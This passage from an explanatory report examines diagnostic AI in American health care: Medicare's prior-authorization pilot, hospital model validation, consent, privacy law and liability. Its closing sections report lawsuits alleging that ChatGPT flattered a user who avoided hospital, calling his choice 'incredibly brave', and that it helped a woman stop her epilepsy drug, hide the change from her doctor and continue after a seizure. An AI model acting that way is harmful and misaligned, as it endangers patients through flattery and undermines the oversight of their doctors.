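The pilot reduced the use of these services. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, and found that visits fell by 15.0% for the spinal injections and 19.5% for the other services, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of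 requiring approval, which might have reduced injections just as much without AI.

Some of the burden has fallen on patients who had been getting the treatment for years. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road to get one injection after his clinic learned that it needed approval. In Texas, officials estimated that contractors approved only 62% of requests on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Some of the rest may have been approved later. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says it uses AI to approve care automatically and never to deny it.

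The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records. The records show that within three months Medicare had asked at least four of the six contractors for explanations or plans to correct problems, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Critics also doubt that busy clinicians will overrule the AI.

A committee of the House of Representatives voted in June to cut off the programme's funding, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). Democrats in both chambers have also introduced resolutions to repeal it, which would need the president's signature. The pilot was still running in November.

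### What only an institution can do

A health system can look for people who never ask for help, which is a reason for institutions to keep a role in prediction despite these disputes. A doctor knows mainly the patients who come to see her, and a chatbot has only the information its users type.

Obermeyer makes this case himself, even though he exposed the best-known failure. About 300,000 Americans a year experience sudden cardiac death. Many would survive if doctors knew who was at risk and implanted a defibrillator, a device that corrects a dangerous heart rhythm. Yet up to a third of recipients never need it. Obermeyer and his colleagues have trained a model on electrocardiograms, and he says it predicts the risk far better than current methods. A health system could run such a model on every electrocardiogram it holds, including those from people who feel well.

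An institution can also compare patients who are competing for the same help. Somebody has to choose the 50 people who get nurse visits. If each doctor argues for her own patients, places may go to those with the most persistent doctors, and people who have no doctor will get none. Human judgement can also be biased, as Obermeyer pointed out to Scientific American.

The third advantage is that an institution can measure its own errors. Obermeyer's team found the bias because one health system held both insurance claims and medical records for nearly 50,000 people. A doctor with four patients in the programme could not have noticed an average difference of one chronic illness. A correction can also reach everyone at once, whereas retraining thousands of doctors takes years. Researchers have also built algorithms to reduce unfairness in human judgement. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through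 Machine Learning* describes one by Pierson and colleagues that addresses disparities in the diagnosis of pain.

This is a strong argument for health-system AI only where the institution uses these abilities on the patient's behalf. An insurer that never reviews unappealed denials has the data to find its mistakes but no financial reason to look for them.

### Do hospitals check their models?

Hospitals can test a model on their own past patients before using it, a step known as local validation. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, analysed by researchers at the University of Minnesota, 61% of those that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. By 2024, 71% were checking all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias.

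These figures are encouraging but uncertain, because hospitals reported on themselves and about half of those invited in 2024 did not reply. A check for bias could mean a thorough audit or a brief look at the vendor's promotional material. There is no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing models in use, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*.

Richer hospitals check their AI models more, as do hospitals that build their own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that build models probably check more because building and checking take similar skills. A poorer hospital that buys a model from its records supplier is therefore less likely to find out if the model fails on its patients.

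A model also needs one named person in charge of it. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends early oversight by people from several disciplines. That makes sense for choosing a target, since a nurse and a finance director will notice different problems. But most hospitals also spread responsibility for evaluating their models, and in 2024 a quarter named four different groups or people. When a model starts to fail, the person in charge should have the authority to switch it off that day.

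Hospitals should also publish what each model predicts, its threshold and what a high score triggers. Obermeyer wants developers to stop selling cost predictors as measures of "health needs". The hospital surveys don't report how many hospitals publish their thresholds.

Audits that compare patient groups need the most care. The auditor has to check the model's scores against blood pressure, later illness or some other measure that isn't the model's own target, or she will approve a model like the one from 2019. She doesn't need to know how the software works, only what it predicted and what happened to the patients. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, would go further and give communities a veto over health AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026).

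A hospital could pass all these checks and still use an accurate, unbiased model to send patients home early because beds are expensive. Whoever approves a model should therefore ask who gains financially from a high score and who gains from a low one.

### Doctors and chatbot companies have interests too

Taking diagnostic AI out of the institution's control would not remove conflicts of interest. Many American doctors earn a fee for each service, so a tool that finds more to test or treat also brings in more money. Fear of lawsuits also encourages more testing, as with the endocrinologist who might order a biopsy she thinks unnecessary because the AI flagged a cyst. A doctor gets paid for giving a spinal injection, and a WISeR contractor gets paid when Medicare doesn't have to cover one, but neither payment depends on whether the patient's back feels better.

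Chatbot companies sell subscriptions and benefit when people keep coming back. That could lead the companies to build chatbots that are agreeable and offer to answer one more question when they should tell someone like Ruth to go to hospital. A company that fears lawsuits might instead build one that sends too many people to a doctor. It is unclear how much either motive affects medical advice. ChatGPT Health made mistakes in both directions in the Mount Sinai test, so the results don't clearly point to either motive.

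Ruth can stop using a chatbot or find another doctor, but she has much less power over her hospital's model, especially if nobody has told her it exists.

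## What must patients be told, and can they refuse?

American doctors and hospitals can usually use diagnostic AI without asking the patient first. California, Texas and Utah require some form of notice, but those rules do not give patients a right to refuse. A patient can easily refuse when one doctor consults one program, but refusing is much harder when a model runs on a whole ward, because the hospital has organised care around the model's scores.

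### What informed consent requires

For informed consent, a patient must be told the facts that matter, understand them, and agree without pressure. She must also be well enough to decide, and Ruth may not have been, because she kept losing track of what she was doing.

Each placement makes a different part of informed consent difficult. Ruth chose the chatbot freely but probably did not know how often it was wrong. Her emergency doctor could have told her about the diagnostic program in a sentence, but may have seen no reason to. The ward model started scoring her before anyone had asked whether she agreed to it.

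The legal debate has mostly been about clinician tools. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a man with prostate cancer who must choose between surgery and active surveillance (monitoring the tumour instead of removing it). His doctor recommends surgery and explains the risks, including incontinence and erectile dysfunction, but does not mention that her recommendation came from an AI system's analysis. Cohen asks whether the man has given informed consent, and whether the answer changes if the doctor overruled the AI without telling him.

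In some American states, doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor would tell the patient. In others, they must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know before deciding. Cohen reads existing law as generally not requiring doctors to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. He sees a stronger case for disclosure when the patient asks, when the AI is especially opaque or plays an unusually large part in the decision, or when its purpose is to cut costs rather than improve the patient's health. Even then, he is not certain that the law requires it.

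### Should doctors mention every tool?

Doctors do not tell patients about every textbook, risk calculator or colleague they consult. The man with prostate cancer needs to know what surgery could do to him, and the risk of incontinence is the same however his doctor reached her recommendation. Notices also become less useful as they multiply. The median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 sepsis scores in one visit, and a notice for each would be absurd. A single notice among 20 pages of admission forms is more practical, but few patients will read it.

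Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) argues that using an AI model differs from looking something up in a journal. A doctor who reads a journal article learns about other patients and decides whether the findings apply to her own. An AI system gives a conclusion about the particular patient, and the doctor may be unable to retrace how the system reached it. The patient may also have an interest in how her data is used, because developers can use it to improve the model.

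In *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, Kiener (2020) argues that doctors must sometimes warn patients about three risks that even the best AI carries: cyberattacks, systematic bias, and a mismatch between the system's assumptions and the patient's own circumstances. The mismatch is the easiest to discuss usefully. If a model assumes that every patient wants to live as long as possible, a man who cares more about avoiding incontinence can tell his doctor, who can then discount the model's advice.

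Patients can do less about bias. *Race in the Machine* calls for a reformed consent process that tells people of colour when a technology used to manage their health probably reflects generations of unequal care. The cost-predicting model in the previous section shows why a patient might want to know this, but a Black patient who learned that the model underestimated her needs could not have corrected her score. Only the health system or the model's maker could have done that. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) want bioethicists to separate respect for patients' choices from the duties to benefit them and treat them fairly. A hospital that discloses a model's bias does something to respect patients' choices, but nothing to benefit them or treat them fairly.

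*Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems* (2024) separates three possible purposes of disclosure: notifying patients about their care, educating them and building trust, and meeting the standard for informed consent. A poster in a waiting room can notify patients, but it isn't enough for informed consent from the man with prostate cancer, who needs to know how much his doctor's advice depends on the AI and how reliable the AI is for men like him.

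Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, propose building on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, argues that they can still do this when how an AI system works is opaque. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and patients can still weigh the benefits and side effects.

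For most uses of diagnostic AI, a general notice is enough. The doctor should discuss the AI with the patient when it could change what the patient chooses: when the doctor cannot justify her advice without it, when she and the AI disagree about something serious, or when nobody will check its output. The man deciding about his prostate needed that discussion, but Ruth did not need it before a blood test.

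### What patients say they want

If the legal standard is what a reasonable patient would want to know, surveys are relevant evidence. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 72% thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care. If AI was used for a diagnosis, 81% wanted to be told, compared with 56% if it was used to schedule an appointment. Sixty-three percent wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care.

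Sixteen percent of people said their providers already used AI, 37% said they did not and 46% were unsure. Since 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in 2024, some of the people who said no were probably mistaken.

86% of White adults wanted to be told about the use of AI in a diagnosis, compared with 64% of Black adults. This complicates the argument that people of colour in particular need this information, though people who have never heard of biased health algorithms have less reason to ask about them.

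The main report, Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out in October. For each of eight tasks, it gives the shares of people who are open to "AI doing this on its own", open to "AI doing this if a human does a final review", and "Not open to AI doing this". The table shows five of the eight tasks.

| Task | AI on its own | AI with a human's final review | Not open |
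|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |
| Diagnosing a condition | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Analysing scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |

Half of adults were therefore open to AI making a diagnosis in some form. Yet when Pew asked how they would feel if their doctor used AI "for things like diagnoses and treatments", 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. At least one adult in ten must have been open to AI diagnosis but uncomfortable with their doctor using AI. The second question included treatment, concerned the person's own doctor and did not mention a final review, any of which could have put people off.

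A survey by West Health and Gallup used different wording and found more support. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that 56% of 5,330 adults would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, but only 9% were comfortable without a doctor's review. A doctor who can override the AI might not look at every decision, so Gallup's question described a weaker safeguard than Pew's final review. The higher figure suggests that people want a doctor available but may not have firm views about what the doctor should do.

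In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), upper-income adults were also more comfortable than lower-income adults with their doctor using AI (43% versus 22%). If AI without a doctor becomes the cheap option, lower-income patients will get it first, even though they are less comfortable with AI in their care.

People seem to accept more risk from AI they choose themselves. In a January 2026 poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, about half of those who used AI had made an important health decision with it without consulting a professional (SSRS, *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI*). In the same poll, the share of adults open to AI in their own care was 42%, down from 52% in 2024 (HealthDay, *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care*, 2026).

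### Does choosing a chatbot count as consent?

Nobody made Ruth open the chatbot, so her use was voluntary in the ordinary sense. The choice is less free for someone who cannot afford a doctor. The bigger problem for both is understanding the risks. Users cannot weigh a risk that nobody has told them about, and a disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis does not explain how it fails.

Showing a single error rate on the screen would also mislead users. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health usually underestimated an asthma attack but never the textbook emergencies, so any average would depend on which illnesses the company tested. A specific warning would help more. When a user mentions asthma, the chatbot could tell her that it has underestimated severe attacks in testing and list the signs that mean she should call an ambulance.

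Patients also need to know where their information goes. In the Pew survey, 51% expected AI to make the security of patients' health information worse, and 8% expected AI to make it better. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), one doctor says that pasting test results into an AI tool with your name attached is risky because you may not know where the data end up.

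### When US privacy law covers a chatbot

Whether the main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects health information depends on who holds it. The law applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their claims, and to their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery* explains that both must protect the information with administrative, physical and technical safeguards.

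The same chatbot can therefore fall inside or outside the law:

- If Ruth's hospital offers her a chatbot and a technology company runs it for the hospital, HIPAA covers what she types.
- If she downloads a chatbot herself, HIPAA usually does not cover it, even if she describes the same fever in the same words.
- If she copies her blood results from the hospital's website into that chatbot, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but usually not the chatbot company's.
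- If her doctor pastes her notes into a consumer chatbot, the doctor remains bound by HIPAA and may have broken it, unless the company has agreed to act as a business associate.

HIPAA also lets a hospital use records for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking permission each time, so it can run a sepsis model on everyone. Ruth's hospital could score her without her permission, but HIPAA requires it to protect her data. HIPAA did not apply to the chatbot company, which had her permission.

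Where HIPAA does not apply, users' privacy depends on state law, general consumer protection law and the company's own promises. Doctronic, for instance, has said it will not train future models on patient data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives people about its privacy practices, but a company can write a policy that permits many uses of their data.

A new California law, AB 1979, will close part of the gap on 1 January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that the law treats businesses that offer health care chatbots as health care providers under the state's medical privacy act. It protects what users type, what they let the chatbot access and what the chatbot infers about them. If Ruth never mentions diabetes but the chatbot infers it from her list of medicines, the law protects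 that inference too.

The definition covers only generative AI marketed as facilitating or supporting health services. A general chatbot that answers many medical questions but isn't marketed for health may fall outside it, so a user's privacy could depend on the company's advertising. At the federal level, a Senate committee unanimously advanced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in July, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

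### What refusing a ward's model would mean

If a patient asks her doctor not to consult a diagnostic program, the doctor can close it. Refusal is harder to accommodate in breast screening, but having two radiologists read the scans is a clear alternative. In the Swedish trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%, from about two per woman to 1.12, so each refusal would add about 0.88 readings. If 10,000 of 100,000 women refused, the programme would need about 8,800 more readings. It could manage that today, but perhaps not after ten years of training fewer radiologists.

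On Ruth's ward, refusing could mean that the hospital hides her alerts, stops calculating her score, or keeps her record out of the data it uses to train and test the model, and each option has different drawbacks.

Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 inpatients refuse to be scored. If nurses compensate by giving each of them an extra five-minute check on each of three daily shifts, other patients lose 12.5 hours of nursing time a day. If the hospital adds no checks, the 50 get the care that the ward gave before it had the model. They would probably lose little, because the model in the invented example two sections ago prevented only about one death per 5,600 inpatients. A benefit that small is also a weak reason to override a patient who objects.

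Withholding data can affect other people more than refusing the alerts does. Audits like the one that exposed the cost-predicting model need many patients' records. If people who distrust the hospital remove theirs, auditors will know least about the patients the model may be failing. A hospital could reasonably let Ruth refuse the alerts but keep her record, under strict privacy rules, to check whether the model works.

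A score that decides who gets help is a different case. If Ruth refuses the model that chooses 50 people for nurse visits, someone must assess her by hand or she loses her chance of a place. The right to refuse matters most when a score can take something away from her, such as paid days of rehabilitation. In those cases the institution may also be using AI to save money, which is one of the few situations where Cohen thought the law might require disclosure.

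### A human decision based on the same score

Some patients who cannot refuse the software would settle for having a person make the final decision. European data protection law limits decisions based solely on automated processing. But a decision can fall outside that category even if the person making it relies almost completely on the software's score.

Suppose software predicts that Ruth will need 16 days of rehabilitation, and she asks for a human decision. The reviewer sees the prediction in her file and knows that his manager tracks how often he departs from it. He approves 16 days. Ruth has received a human decision, but it was not independent of the software's prediction.

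The right is worth more if the reviewer forms his own view before he sees the score and can disagree without risking his job. He should also have information that the software lacked, such as what Ruth's daughter says about the stairs at home. Even then, the score may reach him indirectly. A nurse who examined Ruth because of a sepsis alert will have mentioned sepsis in the notes, and a doctor who never saw the alert will read them.

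California's legislature considered both problems this year. The April version of the California Legislature's *AB 1979* (2026) barred clinical decisions based solely on the output of decision-support software. The version that became law instead requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to use independent judgement. Another bill, AB 2575, would have protected health workers from retaliation for relying on such software or declining to. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because the state's labour commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

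### The notice rules in force

The California and Texas notice rules are narrower than they may sound.

| Law | When it applies | What the patient gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | A clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to a patient about her health | A disclaimer, and instructions for reaching a person | No notice if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message |
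| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes | Disclosure | Nothing on its form, content or timing |
| Texas HB 149 | A provider uses AI in relation to a health service or treatment | Notice by the first day of service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | A hyperlink is enough, and patients cannot sue under the law |

The first law, in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), would not have entitled Ruth to a notice from any of the three systems she met. Her chatbot did not belong to a clinic, the diagnostic program gave its list to her doctor, and the sepsis model sent its alerts to nurses. The law would apply if the hospital later used AI to write to her about her kidney results. But no notice would be needed if a nurse reviewed the message before sending it, and the law sets no minimum for how carefully she must read. An earlier draft, described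 in Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), would have told patients more because it included a label for messages that AI had written and a human had reviewed.

In Texas, Ruth's emergency doctor would have had to tell her about the diagnostic program. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing one. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the law doesn't specify how doctors must disclose AI use, so a spoken sentence might be enough.

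The ward's sepsis model is a harder case because Ruth never interacted with it. The notice in HB 149, part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), is worded for a person "interacting with an artificial intelligence system". The law firm Reed Smith calls this wording "clunky" but expects the state to require notice from organisations that use AI in care. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and a provider first has 60 days to fix a violation.

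California's SB 903 would have required psychotherapists to get informed consent before using AI to record, transcribe or screen their patients. A checkbox buried in the terms of use would not have been enough. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September because he thought its definitions were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools.

Utah requires licensed professionals to prominently disclose their use of AI, according to National Law Review. Mondaq's *Utah Approves AI For Prescription Refill Process* reports that amendments address high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data. In the state's prescribing pilots, the AI acts only on requests that patients start themselves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's online summary of the Doctronic pilot lists identity, prescription and privacy checks, but not what patients agree to. For the acne pilot, officials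 promised a way for patients to get a higher level of care if they want it, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. This is close to a right to refuse, if patients can afford the alternative and do not have to wait months for it.

A draft Utah bill dated 24 November would require providers to tell patients when they use certain AI systems. In the pilots, patients would need more than one notice at the start, because the amount of human review changes. A patient who signs up while a doctor approves every prescription has not agreed to receive one that no doctor will see, so the company should ask her again before it makes that change.

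## Who answers for a wrong diagnosis?

An American patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can sue her doctor and the hospital, and the use of AI changes little about that. She will find it harder to win against the company that made the software. If she relied on a chatbot at home, she may have to bear the loss herself, because the main lawsuits over chatbots' medical advice were still at an early stage in late 2026.

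If nobody had treated Ruth's sepsis for a day and her kidneys had never recovered, who she could sue would depend on where the AI was.

| Placement | What went wrong | Possible defendants | Ruth's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician tool | The program left sepsis off its list, and the doctor sent her home | The doctor, the hospital, the developer | Showing that a competent doctor would have tested for sepsis anyway |
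| Health-system AI | Her score stayed just below the threshold, so no nurse got an alert | The hospital, the developer, and ward staff if they overlooked obvious signs | Showing that the threshold was unreasonable, when every threshold misses someone |
| Patient-held AI | The chatbot told her to rest and drink water | The chatbot company | Showing that the law treats the chatbot as a product, or that the company owed her a duty of care |

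### What Ruth would have to prove

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Ruth would have to show that her doctor fell below the **standard of care**, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done, and that this caused her injury. A wrong diagnosis is not enough by itself, since competent doctors also misdiagnose patients. But if competent emergency doctors test confused 66-year-olds with a fever for sepsis, Ruth's doctor could not excuse herself because sepsis was missing from the program's output.

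Causation can defeat even a strong claim. A civil court usually asks whether the mistake more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 17% of patients like Ruth die if they get prompt treatment and 20% die if treatment comes late. Of every 20 who die after late treatment, 17 would have died anyway, so the chance that the delay killed any one of them is only 3 in 20, or 15%. If the risk of death is *p* with prompt treatment and *q* with late treatment, that chance is

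(*q* − *p*)/*q*,

which exceeds one half only if the delay more than doubles the risk. A family could therefore prove that staff carelessly ignored an alert and still lose. Some American states soften this rule by letting patients claim for a lost chance of recovery.

The hospital can be liable for the negligence of its employees, although many American doctors are contractors, which complicates such claims. It can also be liable for its own negligence. The best-known example is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which a college football player lost part of his leg after staff failed to act on the poor circulation under his cast. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the hospital itself could be at fault for failing to supervise his care.

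For a ward model, the hospital's own negligence matters most, because the hospital chose the software, the threshold and the people who get the alerts. Ruth's lawyers could ask whether the hospital had tested the model on its own patients and what it did about the results. They could also request scores that nobody saw. A hospital that leaves an old sepsis model running silently, as the four American health systems did, may be storing evidence of warnings it could have acted on.

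### Is diagnostic software a product?

A patient who sues a developer would often prefer to claim strict product liability rather than negligence, because she then has to prove that the product was defective and injured her, but not that the company was careless. The defect can be in the design or in inadequate warnings. For a design defect, many states expect her to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult when even the developer can't fully explain how the model works.

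American courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated the same way. A sepsis score seems closer to a chart, while a chatbot's explanation of a fever seems closer to the book.

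Some newer cases concern how a chatbot works rather than what it wrote. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a ruling that treated a chatbot as a consumer product where the claims concerned its design, such as its default settings and lack of safeguards, rather than its ideas or expression. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that classifying a chatbot as a product brings in a well-developed body of law that some call highly punitive, so the consequences could be large if other courts agree.

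Design and expression are hard to separate in medical advice. If a chatbot tells Ruth to rest, she could complain about that advice, or about a design that doesn't have the chatbot ask feverish users whether they are confused. The second complaint is more likely to succeed under this approach, even though the advice kept her at home.

Developers of clinician tools have further protection. The maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass on what the patient needs to know. A vendor's contract may also require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, so the hospital should negotiate that clause before it buys. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found only 51 American court decisions about physical injuries involving software, inside or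 outside medicine. Lawyers advising a hospital about AI therefore have to rely mainly on analogy.

### Blame for following, blame for ignoring

A clinician may be sued for following a wrong output or for ignoring a right one. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) compare these cases in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. A doctor is normally liable only if she departs from the standard of care and the patient is injured. She therefore takes a legal risk if she follows an AI's recommendation of an unusual treatment, but is normally safe if she rejects it and gives the usual one, even when the AI was right. This encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, so patients get little of the benefit.

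That could change as AI becomes common. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts usually defer more to professional custom in medicine. But once most radiologists use AI to look for bleeding in the brain, one who doesn't may have to explain why.

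Experiments with mock jurors suggest how ordinary people would judge these cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or nonstandard care, and the treatment harmed the patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, they did not judge doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care less harshly than those who followed it, although the law as Price and colleagues describe it would have protected the doctors who gave standard care.

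In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether he had met his duty of care. The table shows the share who decided he had not.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
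| AI found it, radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist fared clearly worse when the AI had found the abnormality he missed. It is not clear that he fared better when the AI had missed it too, because those differences could be due to chance. AI could therefore add to his legal risk without giving him much of a defence. In the brain-bleed story, participants were more forgiving when they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. A hospital may therefore protect its doctors by recording its model's false-alarm rate, provided a judge lets the jury hear it.

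These participants read a short story online, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. Most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. Every story ended in harm, so participants knew the doctor had been wrong. But doctors respond to the lawsuits they fear, even ones they would win, so attitudes like these could still lead to more unnecessary scans and biopsies.

### Does the reviewer take the blame for the machine?

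In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples come from outside medicine and include the crash of Air France flight 447, in which pilots used to automation suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves.

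A doctor who has 30 seconds to approve each AI recommendation is in much the same position. She did not choose the software, but her name is on the decision. If a patient sues, the hospital can say that a qualified doctor reviewed the output. Even if her review catches few errors, it lets the patient's lawyers blame her.

The reply is that someone at the bedside must be answerable. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, said in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for the care they give with AI. Ruth cannot question a model about why she went home untreated, but her doctor can explain, apologise and put things right while there is still time. Being answerable also gives the doctor a reason to read the output before approving it, and to refuse a tool she does not trust.

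This is a good argument for making a doctor answer for things she can influence. If Ruth was plainly confused and the doctor didn't ask about it, the doctor should be liable whatever the program advised. But fear of a lawsuit cannot give her more time for each case or help her see a fault that is visible only across thousands of patients. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. By that test, the hospital should answer for the workload and the threshold, and the developer for errors that only its data could reveal.

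A court can divide responsibility among several defendants, but the patient must first find out what each of them did. That is expensive when the developer treats the model as a trade secret and several hospital committees share control of it. The patient may sue the doctor alone because the doctor's notes are the easiest evidence to get.

### Winters: a missed pulmonary embolism

When a patient consults a chatbot alone, there is no clinician to blame. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) contains his account, which no court has tested.

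Winters began using ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model in June 2024, and at first asked about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, it told him to consult a health care provider and explained when to seek medical attention. According to the complaint, such disclaimers became rarer as he used it more. He uploaded test results and scans, and it drew up diets, supplement doses and recovery plans for him.

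In June 2025 he had dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop mid-sermon. Paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. The complaint says that ChatGPT then diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. It allegedly told him his condition would be serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

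On 13 July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT told him it was very probably nothing dangerous. Hours later he was in intensive care with a massive pulmonary embolism, in which clots block the arteries of the lungs. His doctors thought the clots had formed because he moved so little, and that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness.

Those two medical opinions support different claims. If sitting in the recliner caused the clots, the advice to stay there injured him. If he already had small clots in early June, ChatGPT's mistake was to explain away a dangerous illness, and he would have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor who would have found the clots. OpenAI could point to the paramedics, who saw him in person and did not take him to hospital. Both opinions could be right, since weeks of sitting still could have worsened clots he already had.

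Winters claims negligence, defective design and inadequate warnings. To show that a safer design was possible, he points out in the complaint that OpenAI's software already cut off some conversations in which users asked for copyrighted material, and says it could have done the same in medical crises. He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Part of that claim relies on a California law against AI systems that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice. That part has an obvious weakness because the law took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after his embolism.

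Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* reports that, besides damages, the pastor is seeking court orders that could suspend OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors certify that they are safe. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* advises health care organisations, as well as developers, to treat the case as an early warning and review how their AI tools refer patients to a human.

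OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said ChatGPT is not a doctor and nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He called it misguided to blame chatbots alone when a person's own care goes wrong. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, the terms of service make users accept that they rely on outputs at their "sole risk". This clause may help the company, but American courts often refuse to let such clauses block personal injury claims over defective products.

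### Wan: stopping an epilepsy drug

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. Wan had severe epilepsy and took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. Amazon had told her it was eliminating her job, and she worried the drug was affecting her speech in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing the dose.

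ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. The woman's parents allege that it then wrote a schedule that cut her dose to zero in about 25 days, and advised her to hide the change from her doctor before an appointment on 29 January. As the dose fell, she reported confusion and missing time, and ChatGPT allegedly told her that her brain was adjusting. On 9 February she reported a seizure, and it allegedly encouraged her to continue with the reduction. She died on about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

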